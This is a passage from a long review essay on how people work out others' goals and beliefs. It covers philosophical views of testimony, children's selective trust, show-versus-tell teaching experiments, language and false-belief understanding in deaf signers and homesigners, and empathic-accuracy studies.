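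$$P(\text{Bob} \mid \text{confession}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 0.64.$$

How much the probability rises depends on how rarely people say such things when they are false. If Alice wanted money and would still say it one time in five, the probability would rise only to about 0.31.

Richard Moran argued in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) that this picture leaves out what speakers do when they tell people things. A detective should trust a footprint less if he learns that someone left it for him to find, but a listener does not usually trust a statement less on learning that the speaker made it to inform him. On Moran's view, the speaker offers an assurance by presenting herself as answerable for the truth of what she says, and this gives the listener a reason to believe it. Someone who talks in her sleep may give excellent evidence of what she wants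 without telling anyone anything.

Liars give assurances too, which is a difficulty for this view. If a speaker's willingness to answer for her words did not make them more likely to be true, it is hard to see why that willingness should support a belief. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey also point to eavesdroppers, who can learn from a remark that offered them no assurance. The infants in the "koba" experiments were eavesdroppers, and they still drew conclusions about what the listener had learned.

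The two views may describe different parts of the same exchange. A listener needs some reason to think that speakers are usually honest and well informed, and the evidence view supplies one. The assurance view explains why a false statement can wrong the listener as well as mislead him. It also fits statements of intention better than statements about the weather, because a woman who says she will be home by six can make it true, and saying it gives her a reason to.

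The accounts come apart when the speaker is wrong. Suppose that Alice says she will fold the next hand and then calls.

- On Anscombe's view, if she still meant to fold and pushed the chips forward by a slip, the mistake was in her action and her statement of intention was correct.
- For Davidson, her friend could conclude that she had misjudged her own intention, but he would need a particular reason. He could not make sense of her at all if he assumed that she was usually wrong about herself.
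- On the evidence view, she has given a misleading reading, and the friend should rely on her less next time. A lie and an honest error matter differently only in what they predict about her later statements.
- On the assurance view, she owes him an explanation. She may have lied, or she may have simply changed her mind, in which case what she said was true when she said it.

Anscombe later described a case that separates believing what someone says from believing the person. A man says the opposite of what he thinks in order to deceive his listener, but he is wrong about the matter, so what he says is true. A listener who knows that the man is both lying and mistaken can work out the truth from his words, but nobody would say that the listener believed him. The two reversals cancel out, which is also why Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pairs fit. If the listener knows about both reversals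 and only wants a correct answer, this speaker is as useful as an honest one.

### Whom children believe

Even infants do not accept speech from every source. Martin and colleagues cite a study by Koenig and Echols in which 16-month-olds looked longer when a person correctly named objects she could not see than when she named objects she could see. They also cite evidence that infants accept a new word from a person but not from a loudspeaker.

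In 2004, Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who could say which person had been unreliable tended to accept the name the other person gave. Koenig and Harris reported the next year that three-year-olds also prefer someone who seems to know the answer to someone who says she doesn't.

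Children become better at judging which speaker to trust between three and four. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) varied how often each of two speakers was right. Four-year-olds trusted the more accurate speaker even when she had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only if one speaker had never made a mistake. They may have been looking for someone who was always right instead of comparing the two records. In a study by Corriveau and Harris (2009), children of three, four and five at first preferred a teacher they knew to a stranger. After the familiar teacher misnamed things, three-year-olds trusted her almost as much as before, but five-year-olds trusted her much less.

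This gradual adjustment is what one would expect on the evidence view, but another finding fits that view less easily. Vikram Jaswal and colleagues reported in 2010 that three-year-olds looked for a sticker wherever an adult told them it was, and kept doing so although she was wrong every time. When she marked the wrong place with an arrow instead of speaking, children soon learned to look in the other place. If they had treated her words only as a sign of where the sticker was, they should have learned to discount them as quickly as the arrow. Young children seem especially ready to believe what people say, and they have to learn when not to.

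These experiments concern the names and locations of things, which children can sometimes check. Someone who calls a ball a shoe may still know what she wants for lunch, so a child who also distrusts what she says about her own aims could be making a mistake. The studies did not test whether children extend their distrust in this way.

### Telling compared with showing

People can say things about their aims that their actions leave unclear. A cook who folds ten good dumplings has not shown what she would do with a torn wrapper, but she can say that she would throw it away. She can also explain that she folds slowly because she is teaching, so her apprentice doesn't have to guess. The woman who lit a lamp with her forehead could have told an older child that she did it because her hands were cold. People can also describe goals that are years away. A man who takes the bus to save for a house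 makes the same journey as one who dislikes driving, but he can say what he is saving for. Saying "I misread the card" marks an action as a mistake, which a demonstration cannot easily do.

But a listener has to connect the words to things he can perceive. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a computer game to test how much this matters. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between minus ten and ten points. Circles gained points, squares lost them and triangles were worth nothing. Colour set the size of the gain or loss. The learner saw the shapes and colours but not how many points each was worth.

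After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the points helped the learner. Some teachers typed messages, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. Half the teachers in each group could also see the shapes and colours, while the rest saw only the points and so did not know what the objects looked like to the learner. The researchers analysed 164 pairs. The table gives their average scores, out of a possible 186.

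| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the points |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Replayed the round | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who did not share the learner's view barely helped. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher shared the learner's view. A teacher who could not see colours could not write "pink circles are best", and instead wrote messages such as "top left corner is the best", which did not help once the objects had moved. A demonstrator could collect valuable objects and let the learner notice what they looked like.

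Shared words gave learners a more exact idea of the points. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's choices to estimate how much they valued each colour and shape. Those who had watched demonstrations tended to favour circles in general, which was broadly right but ignored differences between colours. Only those whose teachers could describe what they both saw gave enough weight to the best combination, a circle of a particular colour. But many teachers named the most valuable objects at once and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

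Most demonstrators just played as well as they could. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the points in view, and Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where the demonstrators played worse. In Ho and colleagues' coloured grids, by contrast, people who wanted to teach walked back and forth over safe tiles. Demonstrations designed to separate colour from shape might have taught more.

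The same three researchers and Robert Hawkins returned to the question in a 2023 paper in *Cognition*. In an experiment with 416 people, they varied how complicated the rule was, and language worked better than demonstration when the rule was complex. In another with 568 people, they again hid the shapes and colours from some teachers, which badly damaged teaching by language but not by demonstration. They concluded that language transmits rules directly, while demonstrations transmit examples from which the learner has to infer the rules. If the rule in the 2020 game was simple enough for examples to convey, that would explain why the two methods did equally well there when teacher and learner saw the same things.

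In the 2020 game, however, learners could not reply. A teacher who wrote "the first one was good" could not find out that the learner had forgotten which one came first. In conversation, a listener can ask what the speaker means, and two people who see different things can often discover the difference and agree on what to call them. Telling is therefore probably less fragile in ordinary life than it was in the experiment.

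## How exposure to language shapes the understanding of minds

People also talk about what absent people think and want. A father tells his daughter that her brother is searching the cupboard because he thinks the biscuits are still in it. She learns about her brother, and perhaps also that people look for things where they believe them to be, a rule she can apply to everyone she meets. If children pick up such rules from conversation, language affects how they attribute goals even to people they have been told nothing about. Conversation would then be one source of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann use to explain why people agree.

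Theory of mind, or mind-reading, is the ability to work out what others want, think and feel. Hearing children acquire it while they learn to speak and watch people all day, so it is hard to tell which of these they need. Deaf children offer a way to find out, because some spend years or their whole lives without a language they share with anyone. At least nine in ten have hearing parents, who seldom know a sign language.

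### Adults who grew up without a shared language

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, worked with four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, who had learned neither Spanish nor a sign language and had at most a year and a half of schooling. Researchers call such people homesigners, because they communicate through gestures they invented themselves. The gestures have some grammatical regularities, but relatives know them only partly and never use them with each other. The four mixed easily with family, friends and strangers.

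Two other groups helped separate the effects of language from those of schooling. One was six deaf signers from the first cohort of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created among themselves when a school in Managua brought them together. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, the school had 25 deaf pupils when it opened in 1974 and 251 by 1983. These children had schooling and each other's company, but no adults to learn the language from. The other group was eight hearing people who had learned Spanish from birth but had little schooling, mainly because of poverty and distance.

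Three of the four tasks dealt with what can be seen. In the first, the experimenter stood a picture of a cat back to back with one of a cap and asked what each person saw. In the second, the experimenter put a mug or a toy truck on a turntable, and participants picked the photograph that matched the experimenter's view of it. In the third, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid it face down, swapped the duck for a truck and asked what the photograph would show. Everyone passed the first and third tasks, and the groups did equally well on the second, although one homesigner and one Spanish speaker mostly chose the photograph of their own view.

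The fourth task tested understanding of false belief. The psychologist Jennie Pyers had designed it to need very little language. Participants chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four biscuits. All chose the plate of four, then tried a biscuit and found that they were ceramic. They also matched a matchbox with a candle or some cigarettes, then found a key inside the matchbox. Participants then earned money for predicting what someone who had not seen the game would do when faced with the same choices. Anyone who understood that he would be fooled should have predicted the plate of four and the candle or cigarettes.

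| Group | People | First shared language | Average schooling | Predicted the plate | Predicted the matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 | None | 0.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| First-cohort signers | 6 | At 2 to 5 years old | 10.5 years | 3 | 1 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 8 | From birth | 0.4 years | 4 | 3 |

Every participant who got it wrong predicted that the newcomer would act on what the participant knew, and so choose the two real biscuits or match the matchbox with a lock. They remembered the trick, since forgetting it would have led them to the right answer. They also understood the game, because they predicted correctly once the newcomer had discovered the truth. Gagne and Coppola conclude that a lifetime of watching people does not teach someone to predict behaviour based on a false belief.

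Four homesigners are very few for such a conclusion. Seven of the 18 participants predicted the plate correctly. If passing had nothing to do with language, there would still be about a one in nine chance that none of the seven was a homesigner. For the matchbox, which four people passed, the chance is about one in three. Half the Spanish speakers also failed the easier version despite speaking the language all their lives, so language is not enough to pass. Gagne and Coppola suggest that these speakers spend most of their time among relatives and neighbours who fill in whatever they miss. They also raise a problem with using hearing experimenters, since deaf people often find that hearing people know things they do not, and may come to overestimate what a hearing person knows.

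### Successive groups of signers

Nicaraguan Sign Language grew richer as younger children learned it from older ones. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared the first cohort of signers with the second over two years. In one task, described in Scientific American, signers looked at pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, the other moves the toy, and the signer chooses the picture that ends the story. First-cohort signers, who used few signs for ideas such as "know" and "think", more often chose the picture in which the returning boy looks in the new place. They were older than the second cohort and had spent more years around other people, so a lack of social experience is unlikely to explain their errors. First-cohort signers whose language developed during the study also improved at reasoning about false beliefs.

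It is unclear how far that improvement goes. Five of Gagne and Coppola's six first-cohort signers had taken the biscuit and matchbox tests about ten years earlier and did no better the second time. Gagne and Coppola point to deaf Australians who learned to sign late, kept improving as adults and used a sign language with plenty of verbs for mental states. But if new words had helped the Nicaraguans understand false beliefs in general, they should have passed both the biscuit test and the picture test.

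Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 deaf people at a school in Bluefields, Nicaragua, where fluent adults taught the language. In one set of pictures, a man thinks he has caught a fish, but a flap hides an old boot on his line. Participants had to choose the picture that showed what he was thinking. Ten of the 11 who had started to sign by the age of 10 passed both trials of this kind, compared with four of the 11 who had started later. The number of years they had been signing made no detectable difference.

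These early learners started between the ages of 5 and 10 and nearly all passed, while Gagne and Coppola's first-cohort signers started between 2 and 5 and at most half passed. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that age is only part of the explanation and that it also matters whether the people around a child have words for what others think.

### Deaf children of hearing and of signing parents

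Comparisons in other countries show a similar pattern. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2025), a systematic review, reports consistent delays among deaf children born into hearing families compared with those who have deaf parents. Deaf children who sign with their parents from birth generally develop on the same schedule as hearing children, so deafness itself does not seem to cause the delays.

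A child might fail a false-belief test only because the instructions are hard to follow. Several studies support this explanation, finding that children with specific language impairment (a language difficulty not explained by hearing loss) passed false-belief tasks that used simple language but failed wordier ones, according to *Theory of Mind Deficits and Social Emotional Functioning in Preschoolers*. However, *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) cites two studies in which language-delayed deaf children were late to pass even tasks that needed as few words as possible. Their vocabulary and grammar predicted how well they did.

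Hearing parents of deaf children also differ from signing parents in that they often try to get the child's attention by sound and find it harder to keep an exchange going. The delay could come from these broken-off exchanges as well as from missing words. In *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* (2016), children whose parents mainly signed with them were better signers than the others but were still behind. *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs* (2023), which relied on a questionnaire for parents, found delays among children who had received a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing, by the age of 20 months.

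Two results do not fit the pattern well. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22 in an isolated Peruvian city, who had 0 to 16 years of language experience. Thirty-four passed the photograph task, but only seven passed the plates test and 11 passed the matchbox test. Older participants with more language experience did better on the plates test, but language experience did not predict success on the matchbox test. The claim in the title is stronger than these results support. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither the age at which they learned to sign nor how well they signed predicted their scores. But the study's tests, which covered sarcasm and bluffing among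 other things, were probably in writing, which could have hidden the strengths of people who sign better than they read.

### Talk about minds and training

Hearing children vary in language ability as well. In 2007, Karen Milligan, Janet Wilde Astington and Lisa Ain Dack combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven. Children with better language did better on false-belief tasks, and the correlation was moderate to large even after allowing for age. Early language predicted later success on false-belief tasks more strongly than early success predicted later language, as one would expect if language helps. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016) summarises a newer analysis by Kristine Kahr Nilsson and Kristine Jensen de López, covering 17 studies of 745 children. The average child with a language impairment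 scored 0.98 standard deviations below the average for children of the same age, which is lower than about five in six of them.

False-belief understanding is linked to other abilities besides language. Devine and Hughes's *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* combined 102 studies of 9,994 children and found a moderate link with executive function, the ability to hold things in mind and suppress a first response. A child who knows where a toy is has to set that knowledge aside to say where someone else will look for it. Because these abilities tend to develop together, correlations cannot show which one causes the others.

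Training experiments can show, at least in part, whether language improves children's understanding of minds. In 2003, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave three-year-olds three sessions with objects that looked like one thing but were really another. Children who discussed with an adult what each object seemed to be and what it really was got better at false-belief tasks, even though the adult avoided words such as "think". Children who practised sentences like "she thinks that it is a flower", without any deceptive objects, also got better. Children who handled the same objects without the talk did not improve. Gains were largest when the training combined both kinds of language. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* (2018) reports that preschoolers improved after training in verbs about knowledge and belief.

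These results are evidence that talk helps children understand false beliefs, because the children who received it were chosen at random. But three-year-olds will soon pass false-belief tests anyway, and a few sessions may only have sped this up. The homesigners are better evidence that the ability may never develop without language, since their average age was over 31, but there were only four of them.

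### Reasoning about beliefs after losing language

If people needed language each time they reasoned about someone's beliefs, those who lost their language should lose this ability too. Brain damage, often from a stroke, can cause aphasia, the loss of much of a person's language. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man, known as SA, who could hardly make or understand sentences but could still work out that another person would be wrong about what was in a container. In 2006, Ian Apperly and colleagues reported that PH, a man with severely impaired grammar, passed nonverbal tests involving false beliefs, including one person's false belief about what another believed. These cases count most clearly against the idea that people reason about beliefs by silently forming sentences such as "John thinks that the box is empty".

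Brain imaging results fit these cases. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found that an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to stories about people's beliefs than to stories about out-of-date photographs. In 2023, Cory Shain, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found no sign that the brain's language areas take part in reasoning about minds, after controlling for how much language each task contained.

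Experiments with healthy adults have been less consistent. In 2007, Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers showed adults a silent film about a false belief. Those who repeated speech aloud as they heard it during the film did badly on the false-belief task, while those who tapped out a rhythm did well. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe later made the two distractions equally demanding and found that adults did equally well with either.

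SA and PH lost their language as adults, after decades of conversation, whereas the homesigners never had one. These findings make sense if people need language to develop the ability to understand minds but not to exercise it. Conversation could help develop this ability by linking actions to the beliefs and aims behind them. A child who watches her brother open the cupboard sees only what he does, but when her father explains it, she also learns what her brother believed and wanted. After enough such examples, she could interpret a new case that nobody had explained. Schwarzer and colleagues trained their system in the same way, on behaviour paired with the right reward function.

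One imaging study gives this account some direct support. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* (2020) compared children who had signed from birth with 12 who first encountered American Sign Language up to seven years late. In the late group, the brain area that responds to stories about beliefs was less specialised, and resembled that of younger children with similar experience of language. All of them were fluent by the time of the study, so misunderstanding the stories is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the sample was small, and the late learners had also missed years of ordinary social contact.

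### Whether people learn to read minds as they learn to read print

Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, give language a much larger role, arguing that adults teach children to read minds much as they teach them to read print. Both skills involve getting meaning from signs and depend on specialised parts of the brain. Both also vary between cultures, and inherited disorders can impair either. People invented writing too recently to have evolved a brain area for it, yet literate adults have one. So a brain area that specialises in thinking about beliefs need not be inherited either.

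On this account, infants have accurate expectations about behaviour, which Heyes and Frith call implicit mind-reading. Explicit mind-reading, such as being able to say that someone is mistaken, passes from one generation to the next through verbal instruction. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2018) extends the claim to imitation and language.

Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, dispute the comparison between mind-reading and reading print, including the claim that both vary equally across cultures. Many societies have lived without writing, but anthropologists have not found one whose members never explain each other's actions by what the other person wants. Children in societies without writing do not always pass false-belief tasks, but they do improve between the ages of three and eight. BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* adds that the opposite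 view, that evolution alone produced mind-reading, has trouble explaining why people in different cultures read minds differently and why they so often get it wrong.

A further objection is that verbal instruction presupposes some mind-reading, because a child can learn about minds from what her father says only if she can work out what he means. Heyes and Frith could answer that implicit mind-reading is enough to begin with, but the homesigners seem to do more. *Interactive Repair in Homesign Reveals the Theory-of-Mind Abilities* (2025) examines how they ask a partner to clarify something they have not understood. To do this, a person has to recognise that the partner meant something and that they have not understood it, which is what Grice's account of communication requires. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* (2023) similarly notes that when deaf children invent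 gestures, their families have to infer what a new gesture means, and when they fail, the child changes it or gives it up.

The 2025 paper still accepts that homesigners lag behind people with ordinary exposure to language, and suggests that language closes the gap. This claim is weaker than Heyes and Frith's and fits the evidence better. On this view, people need no instruction to develop enough mind-reading to communicate, and they learn to reason about mistaken beliefs with the help of what others tell them.

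Even implicit understanding of minds may depend on conversation. Gagne and Coppola cite two studies in which deaf infants and children, some as young as 17 months, did poorly on tests that recorded only where they looked. But such tests of belief have replicated badly. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (2020), hearing four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance on one, and their scores were unrelated to their verbal ability.

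### Goals without false beliefs

Nearly all the evidence that language shapes mind-reading comes from false-belief tests, which measure only part of the ability, as The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* points out. The smaller body of evidence about goals suggests that people depend less on language to understand them. Infants who cannot yet talk already seem to expect a reaching hand to go for a particular object. Gagne and Coppola's homesigners managed trials that required predicting which sticker another person would like, and they understood pointing.

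The best evidence comes from a second task that Morgan and Kegl gave their 22 signers. The signers watched a silent cartoon in which a man, Mr Koumal, sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes. A devil and an angel argue over whether he should keep it, and a beggar steals it while he hesitates. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of eight mental states each signer described, including the devil's desire for the money and the angel's aim of returning it for a reward. Late starters averaged 5.6 of the eight and early starters 6.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

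Eight of the 22 had failed the false-belief test, and five of those eight still described six or seven of the mental states. They tended to leave out the woman's ignorance of her loss, which only three mentioned, and the beggar's deception, which only two mentioned. Late learners talked about desires, decisions and purposes about as often as early learners did. But retelling a cartoon is an easier test than predicting what someone will do, because a signer could describe a familiar scene without working out what the characters had in mind. The signers had also been learning the language for at least a year, so the result doesn't show what people without any language can do. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (2015) also found that first-cohort signers switched between characters' points of view as readily as the second cohort when telling stories.

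Someone who understands goals but not false beliefs would still misjudge some goals. When the brother opens the cupboard, an observer who assumes the brother knows the biscuits have moved has to conclude that he wants something else from it. Gagne and Coppola asked participants to predict what the newcomer would choose, not what he was trying to get, so their results don't show whether homesigners make this mistake.

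## How much adults learn about others by listening and asking

Adults who share a language can learn what someone has in mind by watching and listening to her, and in ordinary conversation they do both at once. To find out how much each contributes, psychologists film people talking and then let observers see, hear or read only part of the recording.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

William Ickes and colleagues introduced the usual method of measuring empathic accuracy in 1990. A camera records two people talking. Each then watches the film, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. An observer watches the same film, pauses at the same points and guesses what the person wrote. The more closely the guesses match the notes, the higher the observer's empathic accuracy.

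Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, used the method to test what each channel contributes. They filmed pairs of students who each listed five influential films and then tried to persuade each other of their choices for a two-dollar prize. They took 16 excerpts of about half a minute from the recordings, featuring six speakers. Half ended at a point where the speaker had reported a thought, such as "Stop going so fast", and half where the speaker had reported a feeling, such as "bored".

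Hall and Schmid Mast gave the excerpts to 197 other students. Some got video with sound, some only sound, some silent video and some a transcript. Judges awarded each guess up to 2 points, so a perfect score was 32. The average was 6.9. To estimate the chance score, Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled the answers of 17 participants so that they no longer matched the excerpts, and these averaged 1.9. This suggests that people can infer each other's thoughts better than chance, but not very well.

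Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, thought that a test with written answers might favour observers who had heard or read words. They filmed people describing good and bad events in their lives. The speakers then watched their own films and moved a marker along a nine-point scale to show how positive or negative they had felt from moment to moment. Ninety-three observers used the same scale to rate the speakers' feelings in 20 films each, drawn from 11 speakers. An observer's score was the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

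Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, ran five experiments with 1,772 people. In two of them, observers judged recordings of friends teasing each other and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 8, how strongly each friend had felt each of 23 emotions. The score was the average difference between these estimates and the friends' own ratings. In one of the two experiments, some observers heard a flat synthetic voice read the words.

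| Study | How to read the score | Picture and sound | Sound only | Silent picture | Words without the speaker's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Schmid Mast, usual instructions | Points out of 32 | 9.06 | 8.86 | 4.15 | 6.12 |
| Zaki and colleagues | Correlation | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.21 | Not tested |
| Kraus, first experiment | Average miss, lower is better | 2.71 | 2.57 | 2.74 | Not tested |
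| Kraus, fifth experiment | Average miss, lower is better | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.73 | 2.97 |

### What the picture adds

In all these experiments, observers who only heard a person did better than observers who only saw her. The advantage was about 1.8 standard deviations in Hall and Schmid Mast's figures, which come from only 13 listeners and 14 viewers, and 0.35 and 0.90 in Kraus's two larger samples.

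The studies differ on whether seeing a person helps someone who can already hear her. In Zaki and colleagues' experiment it helped considerably. In Hall and Schmid Mast's it made no detectable difference. *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony*, a later study with a design like Zaki and colleagues', also found no gain from seeing as well as hearing. In all five of Kraus's experiments, people did slightly worse when they could also see the person, by between 0.16 and 0.36 standard deviations.

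Two of Kraus's other experiments suggest that seeing the other person slightly reduces accuracy. In one, pairs of strangers talked about food or films, once with the lights on and once in total darkness, and guessed each other's feelings better in the dark. He had recorded the conversations with night-vision cameras, and he played the dark ones to new observers. Those who only heard them did better than those who also saw the picture. He suggests that faces draw attention away from the voice, and people on video calls reported attending less to pitch, speed and volume than people on voice-only calls. But in the call experiment, the only one he had registered in advance, the voice-only call had an advantage only when it came second.

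Different scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement. An observer who rates every feeling two points too high is off by two points on Kraus's measure, but the error wouldn't affect the correlation that Zaki and colleagues used. Kraus also tried a correlation, across emotions instead of across time, and voice alone still did better when he combined the five experiments. The studies also used different material. Someone describing a painful event may show from second to second how bad it was, whereas friends who tease each other probably smile throughout.

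### What the voice adds

In Hall and Schmid Mast's study, students who read the transcript scored well below students who heard the words, so listeners must have learned something from tone of voice. The words still mattered most. Excerpts that observers found easy with picture and sound were nearly always easy for readers too (a correlation of 0.90 across the 16 excerpts), but the correlation with silent pictures was only 0.33.

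In Kraus's experiment, by contrast, observers who heard a synthetic voice did worse than those who watched in silence. Teasing may be hard to interpret from words alone. One of the women used her friend's initials to call her "Attention Deficit", and only the delivery would show whether she meant it fondly. The machine's monotone could also have misled people, because a listener may take a bored tone for the speaker's mood, whereas a reader can imagine a friendly one. The experiment therefore probably understates what words alone can convey.

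It also matters whether observers are trying to work out feelings or thoughts. When Hall and Schmid Mast asked only about feelings, the excerpts that were easy to judge with picture and sound tended to be easy without sound as well. When they asked only about thoughts, that link disappeared. This result is only suggestive because there were 16 excerpts, but it fits their informal survey of 19 adults about what words and nonverbal cues express. Most of those who saw a difference thought that words express thoughts and nonverbal cues express feelings.

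Zaki and colleagues and Kraus measured only feelings, which limits how far their results apply to goal attribution. The thoughts in Hall and Schmid Mast's excerpts come closer to goals, since someone who thinks "Stop going so fast" wants something. Under the usual instructions, students who only heard the speakers earned 4.9 of the 16 points available for thoughts, and students who only saw them earned 1.9.

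Accuracy also depended on the speaker. Zaki and colleagues had speakers fill in a questionnaire about how openly they show emotion, and observers generally judged the more expressive speakers more accurately. Observers' own scores on an empathy test made no difference.

### Imagining another's viewpoint or asking about it

A common piece of advice is to put yourself in the other person's shoes. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described a set of mind-reading tests to 336 people online, and 68% expected this advice to improve scores. The researchers then ran 25 experiments to test whether it did.

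In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a face or posture, picked the word that best described a pair of eyes, or said whether a smile was genuine or an answer was a lie. Half of the 1,103 people in the main comparison received no special instructions. The other half read instructions to adopt the stranger's perspective as if they were that person. This second group reported trying harder and took longer, but was slightly less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations. Few of the individual experiments clearly showed this difference in accuracy, and one showed the opposite.

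Participants in the earlier experiments knew nothing about the strangers, so in the next nine experiments 825 people guessed the tastes or opinions of someone they knew or had just talked to, often a spouse or partner. Imagining that person's viewpoint again made them slightly less accurate on one measure and made no difference on two others.

The instruction did help with one kind of task. Four experiments included a harder version of the false-belief tasks that psychologists give to children, in which a girl's violin is moved while she is out of the room. Participants who took her perspective were less inclined to think she would look in the new place. Taking her perspective helps here because the only likely mistake is to assume that she knows what the participant knows. In other tasks, people often guess well by assuming that others resemble them. Eyal and colleagues cite a study by Hoch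 in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had assumed that their spouses agreed with them completely.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples. One partner rated their agreement with 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale, and the other guessed the ratings. Before guessing, some guessers wrote for about five minutes about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others used about the same time to ask their partner about either ten or all 20 of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the guessers still had to turn the answers into numbers.

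| What the guesser did first | Average miss (0 to 6) | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all 20 | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

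Asking about every statement reduced guessers' average error by 1.85 standard deviations compared with being free to use any strategy, while imagining the other person's view increased it by 0.68. Guessers who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half, probably because the statements came from a survey whose items were chosen to be unrelated. In real life, one answer often helps with the next question. For example, someone who learns that his wife hates cities can guess what she would think of spending a year in Paris.

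Eyal and colleagues explain the result by the lack of new information: people who imagine being someone else rely on what they already believe about that person, and imagining doesn't make those beliefs more accurate. Likewise, an observer of the poker hand who imagines being Alice sees no new cards and hears no confession, so the odds that she wants money should stay the same.

The guessers were about equally confident whatever they had done. Even those who had asked about every statement believed they had got about 15 exactly right, when they had got fewer than nine. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this field, likewise reports that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective strategy. If so, people may ask less often than they should, because guessing feels just as reliable.

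### Asking in ordinary conversation

People do often ask about what the other person has just said. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations in 12 languages from eight language families. In all of them, listeners can signal trouble with a message, for example with "Huh?", "Who?" or "You mean her brother?", and the speaker then repairs it. This happened about once every 1.4 minutes on average. Deaf people who grew up without a shared language also ask their partners to clarify.

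Such frequent repairs should make telling more reliable in conversation than in Sumers and colleagues' computer game, where learners could not reply. But most repairs probably concern a missed word or an unclear name, so the figure does not show how often adults ask about each other's aims.

Young children ask about other people's aims. In 2001, Anne Hickling and Henry Wellman analysed recordings of four English-speaking children's everyday talk, from about two and a half to five years old, for questions and explanations about causes. Much of what the children asked and explained was about why people do things. A child who asks "Why is he doing that?" is asking about an aim that the behaviour alone leaves open. The recordings cover only four children and do not show how much the children learned about people from the answers.

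### Scoring people against their own account

An observer in these studies is scored as correct when she agrees with the person she is judging. If a man is angry but does not know or admit it, an observer who sees the anger in his face loses points and one who believes his words gains them. The method may therefore favour words partly because the speaker supplies the correct answers. How often people's accounts of themselves are true is a separate question. The bias could arise in several ways, and some of the findings hold despite them.

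Written answers are the easiest problem to avoid. Zaki and colleagues used a sliding scale instead, and observers were still more accurate with sound than with silent pictures. But they kept the practice of having speakers rate themselves while watching their own films. Hall and Schmid Mast worry that speakers may partly work out what they must have felt from hearing what they said. A woman who hears herself describe a failed exam may, like an observer, mark the moment as unhappy because people who fail exams usually are.

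This difficulty doesn't affect Kraus's results, because his speakers rated their feelings at the time, without watching a recording. Observers who heard them still did better than observers who only saw them. Nor does it undermine the evidence that tone helps. A bias towards words should help people who have only the words, but readers did worse than listeners in Hall and Schmid Mast's study, and people who heard the synthetic voice in Kraus's study did worst of all.

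Some tests avoid self-report by asking questions with factual answers. In the 1970s, Dane Archer and Robin Akert showed people scenes and asked questions such as which of two speakers had authority over the other. Reading a transcript did not help people answer. In a later test, Archer and Akert found sight and sound about equally useful. Hall and Schmid Mast note that the words in such tests reveal little. The results therefore don't establish that words matter only when the correct answers come from the speaker's own report. They show that people can answer without informative words, but not how much such words would have helped.

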